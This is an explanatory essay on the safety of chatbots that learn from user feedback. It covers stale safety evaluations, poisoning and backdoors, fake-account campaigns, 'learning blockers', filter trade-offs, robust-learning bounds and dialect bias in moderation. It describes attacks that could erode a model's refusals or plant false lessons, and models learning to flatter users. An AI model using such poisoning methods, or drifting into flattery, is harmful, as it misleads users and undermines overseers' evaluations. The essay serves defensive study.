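### Safety tests that expire

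Outside evaluators have even less time than the operator. A government institute that tests a model assumes that people will use that same model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this assumption fails when a model learns from its users, because the test describes a version no longer in use. If an operator released a new version every five hours, it would release about 67 versions during a two-week evaluation.

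The Oxford post gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from whether users are satisfied, it may gradually learn to give in whenever someone objects. The original test of its refusals would then be out of date, even though nobody had attacked the assistant.

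This is a thought experiment, and the post doesn't measure how quickly real models change. In January 2026 its author thought continual learning at scale was still far off for the leading models. Cursor described its five-hour cycle two months later. Composer's weights stay fixed between releases, so each version could in principle have its own evaluation, but a thorough one would take far longer than five hours.

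The post suggests several remedies but says that none is fully developed. Regulators could monitor models continuously, and could require a new evaluation whenever a model differs too much from the version they tested. Operators could keep logs of what the model learned, or store safety behaviour in a part of the model that user feedback can't change.

The effect of a limit on how much a model can change would depend heavily on how regulators measured the change. A thousand harmless improvements in style might change the weights more than one backdoor does. Keeping safety behaviour separate is also difficult, because ordinary training stores it in the same weights as everything else. The Oxford post expresses hope that researchers will learn to check whether the internal mechanisms behind a model's refusals survive each update, but current methods for studying those mechanisms assume that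 the model doesn't change.

Private memories also make test results go out of date, even if the shared weights never change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an agent may build up months of memories after its release. Evaluators could write artificial memories for it but would struggle to imitate the long chains of events that lead to real ones. Retesting the agent at intervals would be more realistic but much more expensive.

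The same post suggests giving a model a little extra training in good character each day before its release. At present, developers usually influence a model last, because their safety training comes after it has learned from everyone else. They lose that advantage when the model learns from users, and daily training would restore some of it. However, daily training might also hide a backdoor without removing it.

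### Going back to an older version

Since tests will miss some contamination, the operator needs a way to undo it. Restoring old weights is simple if the operator has kept them, but it removes every true lesson the model has learned since. If the operator discovers after three months that the model learned a false drug dose, it has to choose between losing three months of corrections and retraining without the bad data. The operator can only do the latter if it has recorded which examples went into each version.

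The operator also has to remove the poisoned examples from its stored data, or the next candidate will learn the same thing. It must check conversations from when the contaminated model was in use as well, because they contain that model's replies, and some users will have given a thumbs up to the wrong dose.

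## The trade-off between learning quickly and resisting bad teachers

Going back to an older version of a model loses true lessons, and so do some other defences. *Plasticity* is how readily a model takes up true and useful new input, and *resistance* is how little it changes under adversarial teaching. A chatbot that ignores its users has perfect resistance and no plasticity, and one that believes everybody has the reverse.

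Researchers who study continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, more often focus on a different trade-off, between stability and plasticity. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe it as adapting to new data without forgetting old knowledge. Forgetting is a separate problem from accepting false claims. A chatbot could remember everything from its pretraining and still accept a false claim about a drug that came out last week, or it could reject every false claim and still lose its Croatian after a year of training on English conversations.

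Attackers can also target a model's ability to learn. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss, 2026) describes "learning blockers", manipulated data that make it harder for a model to learn its current task or later ones. They are hard to detect because the damage may not appear until the model is given new data. So if a model learns very little from a batch of conversations, its operator can't assume that the defences worked, because the batch may have contained learning blockers.

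### What a filter throws away

Suppose users send a chatbot a million messages and 5% of them are hostile. A filter catches 90% of the hostile messages and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones:

| | Hostile | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Removed | 45,000 | 47,500 |
| Kept | 5,000 | 902,500 |

More than half of the messages it removes are honest, because there were so many honest messages to begin with. If only 1% of the messages were hostile, the same filter would remove 9,000 hostile messages and 49,500 honest ones.

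A stricter filter might catch 99% of the hostile messages but reject 20% of the honest ones. It would remove 190,000 honest messages and still let through 500 hostile ones, more than attackers needed in some of Hillel's and Souly's experiments.

Losing 5% of honest messages at random would do little harm, since a chatbot could learn much the same things from the rest. In SafetyMix, removing suspicious users and examples lowered accuracy by only one percentage point when everyone was honest. But a filter's mistakes usually aren't random. Suppose 9,500 of the honest messages correct something the chatbot gets wrong, and the filter rejects 60% of these because it makes the same mistakes as the chatbot. The operator loses 5,700 corrections, while the overall rejection rate for honest messages can still be 5%.

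Real filters may also reject far more than they should. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters for pretraining data and three guardrails, which are models that block harmful prompts or replies. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the web and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures probably overstate the error rate on ordinary text.

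### What waiting costs

An operator can instead wait until several users report the same thing. Suppose a claim starts with a 1% chance of being true, and each independent report is four times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds are 1 to 99 at first, and each report multiplies them by four:

| Independent reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4% |
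| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 6 | 98% |

How long the operator should wait depends on how much harm a false lesson would do. If it would do nine times as much harm as a true one would do good, the operator should wait until the claim is at least 90% likely to be true, which takes five reports. If it would do 99 times as much harm, the operator needs seven. On a subject that gets one report every two months, seven reports take more than a year, and the chatbot keeps giving the wrong answer in the meantime.

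The calculation also assumes that the reports are independent. Six accounts run by one person should count as one report, so the claim's probability should stay near 4%. An operator that counts them separately will put it at 98%. At the American price in the Cambridge study, getting six fake accounts past a phone check would cost about $1.56. Honest reports can also fail to be independent, for instance if six people have read the same mistaken article.

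Waiting longer may not help if the operator can't tell a campaign from independent users. Suppose that for one in every hundred false claims, campaigners imitate the reports a true claim would attract. Any pattern of reports is then at most a hundred times more likely for a true claim than for a false one. If a claim starts with a 1% probability of being true, no number of reports can raise that above about 50%.

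### The price of limiting strangers

Better algorithms can reduce this trade-off, but they can't always remove it. Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that if a recommender system guarantees that n fake accounts can do at most c units of total damage, it must in the worst case discard an amount of information from each genuine rater that grows in proportion to log(n/c). Their own system, the influence limiter, makes this guarantee.

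The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Some will be right by luck, and their ratings look much like a knowledgeable person's first few. The recommender has to limit the guessers, so it must often limit the knowledgeable person too, until it has seen enough ratings to tell them apart. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter loses at most a constant multiple of what any recommender that limits the guessers must lose.

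Because of the logarithm, the loss grows slowly with the number of fake accounts. If c is 1, protecting against 40,000 fake accounts loses about twice as much information per rater as protecting against 200. The limit also applies to everything a person ever contributes, so it works like a probation period. Someone who rates films for years would barely notice it, but someone who gives a chatbot two thumbs down and never rates it again might have no influence at all. If most users rarely give feedback, much of the information they offer could be lost during probation.

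The theorem doesn't formally cover chatbots, because it makes the same assumptions as the limiter about later ratings and immediate damage. But a chatbot's operator also has to tell a knowledgeable newcomer from a lucky guesser, usually with less evidence.

### A game between attacker and defender

Hu and Duan treat continual learning as a game. In each round, a new batch of data arrives and the attacker may alter it. The defender then decides how strongly to keep the model's weights close to their previous values. The attacker tries to maximize the model's total error on everything it has learned, and the defender tries to minimize it.

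In the simplest case, the model learns a single number:

new estimate = c × old estimate + (1 − c) × reported value

The defender chooses c, which lies between 0 and 1. A high c makes the model slow to change. Suppose a chatbot starts with a drug dose of 50 mg when the right dose is 40 mg. Honest reports average 40 mg, but attackers can shift the average to 60 mg. After 50 rounds, the expected estimate is:

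| c | With honest reports | With shifted reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40.1 mg | 59.9 mg |
| 0.98 | 43.6 mg | 56.4 mg |
| 0.999 | 49.5 mg | 50.5 mg |

In each row, the chatbot moves as far towards the false reports as towards the honest ones, because the rule cannot tell them apart. With c at 0.999, the attackers achieve almost nothing, but the chatbot hardly learns the right dose either.

Hu and Duan use an example like this to prove that no method of this kind can guarantee the model will learn the right answer if the attacker keeps shifting a fixed share of the batches. There is also no guarantee if the attacker adds random noise to a fixed share of the batches and can increase the noise as training continues. Two weaker attacks are manageable: large changes to a limited number of batches, and limited noise in all of them.

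When attacks are rare, a sudden large change in the model is hard to interpret, because a bad batch may have just corrupted the model or a good batch may be correcting earlier damage. Hu and Duan's check compares the last two updates in a way that cancels out the effect of anything earlier. If the difference is unusually large, the system discards both updates, because either one could be the bad one.

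They tested this on two collections of small images, each split into 100 batches, ten of them poisoned. The check detected every attack, and with one collection the model stayed about as accurate as without any attack. However, each alarm can make the model lose an honest batch as well as the poisoned one. For constant noise, they proposed a different defence, which keeps the model's weights closer to their old values wherever noise would do the most damage.

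The guarantees assume a linear model and a single truth that never changes, which is much simpler than a chatbot's situation, and Hu and Duan leave large neural networks to future work. The impossibility result covers only methods that resist attacks by staying close to the old weights. An operator with clean data from elsewhere can do better. In the image tests, a method that replayed saved clean images did better under rare attacks than a standard method that only limited changes to the weights, but worse under constant noise.

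The dose example should still apply to a language model that has only users' reports to learn from. If true and false reports look the same, a larger model can't distinguish them.

### Learning when some of the feedback is corrupt

The outlook is better if attackers can corrupt only a limited amount of feedback. Researchers often study this with *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options and sees only the result of the one it chose. For example, a chatbot might have two ways of explaining compound interest and learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings which works better. A learner's *regret* is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option.

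In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) let an attacker alter some of the results and measure the attack by C, the total size of the alterations. If a thumbs up counts as 1 and a thumbs down as 0, flipping 500 ratings gives a C of at most 500.

An ordinary fast learner tries both explanations in turn and drops one for good once it looks clearly worse. An attacker who corrupts the first few results can therefore get rid of the better explanation. A simple defence is to widen the margin of error on each option's average result:

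margin = √(L/n) + C/n

Here n is the number of times the learner has tried the option. L depends mainly on the length of the experiment and is about 20 for two options, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure. Without protection, the learner needs about 8,000 tries of each explanation before it acts on a difference of 0.1 in their average results. To withstand a C of 500, it needs about 24,000 tries of each, even if nobody attacks.

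Lykouris and colleagues found a more efficient method. They run a fast learner and a slow, cautious one together, and randomly give the slow learner one round in C. If C is 500, the slow learner receives about one unit of corruption on average, because the attacker can't know in advance which rounds that learner will get. When the slow learner rejects an option, the fast one has to drop it too. If the operator doesn't know C, they can run a series of learners, each slower and harder to mislead than the last.

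This method learns almost as quickly as an ordinary one when nobody attacks, but under attack its regret grows in proportion to C. Lykouris and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable for any method that learns as quickly as possible from clean data. Such a method soon stops checking the option that looks worse, so an attacker only has to corrupt the few results behind that decision.

Later work applies the idea to comparisons between two options, which are closer to the data used for preference tuning. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, proved a bound on regret that, apart from minor factors, is proportional to

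√T + C

where T is the number of comparisons and C is the number the attacker flips. With a million comparisons, √T is 1,000, so flipping just 0.1% of them doubles the bound. Flipping 5% makes it 51 times as large. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, found a similar bound for a form of reinforcement learning from human preferences.

More raters help with some errors but not with others. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), M sources each judge the same K comparisons. Each source may depart from the ideal judgment by a total of up to ω. The best achievable regret is roughly

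√(K/M) + ω

With 10,000 comparisons, 100 sources and an ω of 50, this comes to 10 + 50. Increasing the number of sources to 10,000 reduces the first term to 1 but leaves the second at 50. Extra sources average out random mistakes but can't remove a bias they all share, such as a weakness for flattery. Pooling all the judgments as if they were unbiased can be much worse, with regret on the order of 5,000 in this example.

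These bounds are all hard to apply to a language model. They assume that the best answer stays the same, and Ni and Lai also assume that the reward is a simple weighted sum of known features. And because regret is a total over all conversations, a chatbot could have very low regret and still give a dangerous answer to the one person in a million who asks about an obscure drug.

Some people distort their feedback to get their own way, without wanting to damage the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls a training method strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The paper shows that, in the worst case, one dishonest rater can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method.

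But with k raters, a strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit, or 1% if there are 100 raters. The proof relies on a theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either obey one particular voter or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case with a method based on the median of the raters' estimated preferences. This method is nearly strategyproof, but it requires further assumptions, including that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently. An operator may reasonably tolerate some exaggeration by raters instead.

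### A lone expert

If most users believe that butter treats burns, the doctor who recommends cold water may fail a content filter and get a bad record. Waiting for corroboration doesn't help either, since the doctor's report raises the probability of the claim to only 4%. If five other users insist on butter, and each report counts against the claim as strongly as the doctor's counts in favour, the probability falls to about 0.004%.

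The doctor needs someone to check the correction itself instead of counting how many people agree with it. If a reviewer is a thousand times more likely to approve a true claim than a false one, a single approval raises the probability that the correction is true from 1% to 91%.

### Breaking news

Suppose a regulator recalls a medicine this morning. News of the recall contradicts what the chatbot has already learned, and many of the first people to mention it may have new accounts. Quarantining the news for a month would make it useless to anyone about to take the medicine. With Wang and Feizi's 24 monthly models, the new answer could take over a year to get the most votes.

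Counting reports doesn't solve the problem. Thousands of people may mention the recall by lunchtime, but a false rumour can spread just as widely, and if everyone repeating it saw the same post, their reports count as only one independent report. The bandit results don't help either, because they assume that the best answer never changes.

The chatbot would do better to look up the regulator's notice when someone asks about the recall. The operator can add it to the weights later, through a staged release. The chatbot can stay up to date without learning the news from its users, provided it chooses its sources carefully.

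### A dialect that filters misread

Filters also make more mistakes about some people's language than others'. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections of tweets.

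Newer work shows the same problem. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a model translate prompts for image generators into several English dialects. One open filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% of the same prompts in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Adding a comparable number of random typos to the standard prompts did not produce the same increase.

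OpenAI's moderation service made the opposite mistake, catching 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English but only 26.9% in African American English. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a safety company, argue that both kinds of mistake happen because systems judge messages by their vocabulary instead of by what the messages do. If so, loosening a filter for a dialect would let more honest messages through but give the dialect's speakers less protection from abuse.

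Reward models have a related weakness. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on pairs of replies where the better one was already known. When software rewrote the text in African American English, the models' accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and all 17 gave the rewritten replies lower scores. Results were more mixed for text written by people. Six models preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the African American English version, and two showed no clear preference. These texts had no prompts, which may have affected the scores.

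Reputation systems can magnify a filter's bias. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 5% of honest users' messages in general, but 10% for honest speakers of one dialect, and the operator excludes anyone with at least three rejections in ten messages. If the errors are independent, this excludes about 1.2% of the first group and 7.0% of the second. The filter's error rate is twice as high for the dialect's speakers, but they are about six times as likely to be excluded.

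### The case for never learning shared lessons from users

An operator can benefit from users' complaints without training a shared model on their words or ratings. If users report that a medical answer is wrong, staff can check it and write the training examples themselves. The operator can store personal preferences in private notes. It gives up the extra benefit of training on users' input directly, but that benefit may be small. For BlenderBot 3x, paid workers' judgments produced a better filter than a much larger number of users' ratings.

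The possible harm is much harder to limit. A few hundred examples may be enough to contaminate a model, and nobody can reliably remove one bad lesson from its weights. Even if the operator excluded every attacker, honest users might still teach the chatbot to flatter them.

### The case for learning from them widely

Refusing to learn also does harm, because people keep getting the old wrong answers. Staff can't correct mistakes they never hear about, and may not have time to correct all the others. Users know that a government form has moved, that the instructions fail on a particular phone, or that the chatbot's Croatian sounds stilted. Jin and colleagues also found substantial gains from training on users' follow-up messages after filtering out the bad feedback.

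Jin and colleagues also compared the variety of real users' requests with that of two collections made for preference tuning. They measured variety as the average difference in meaning between requests. Real users' requests scored 0.865, and the two collections scored 0.751 and 0.848. The gap between real users' requests and the second collection is small, so a carefully made collection may cover nearly as wide a range.

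A ban also wouldn't keep strangers from teaching the model. Pretraining already uses text from the public web, where anyone can publish, and paid annotators have biases too. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its author was probably writing in African American English.

The case for a ban is most convincing for factual claims that few people can check and that could hurt someone. The case for letting users teach the chatbot is much stronger for things they know first-hand, such as whether its instructions worked or how people speak their dialect. Only users know whether they enjoyed an answer, too, but GPT-4o showed that learning from this is risky.

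### What eases the trade-off

Trusted labels let an operator see what its filter discards. If reviewers read 1,000 of the rejected messages in the million-message example, they should find about 510 honest ones. Sorting these by language and dialect would show which groups lose the most honest messages. Kim and colleagues also reduced the bias in a filter by retraining it on equal amounts of each dialect. Most of the benefit came from showing the filter each dialect equally often, which an operator can do even with few examples of some dialects, as long as those examples are labeled correctly.

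Checkable outcomes let an operator reward people for being right instead of for agreeing with others. If a user's fix for a program passes tests that the user didn't write, the operator has good evidence that it works, even if everybody else suggested something different. Under Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, raters who want as much influence as possible should rate honestly. But many outcomes arrive late or provide little evidence. For example, most minor burns heal even if someone puts butter on them, so a healed burn doesn't show that butter helped.

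Making accounts more expensive makes it more likely that six reports come from six people. Suppose higher prices reduce the share of false claims that attract a convincing campaign from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. For a claim that starts with a 1% probability of being true, the highest probability that reports can justify then rises from about 50% to about 99%. Higher prices would not prevent six honest people from repeating an error they had all read in the same article.
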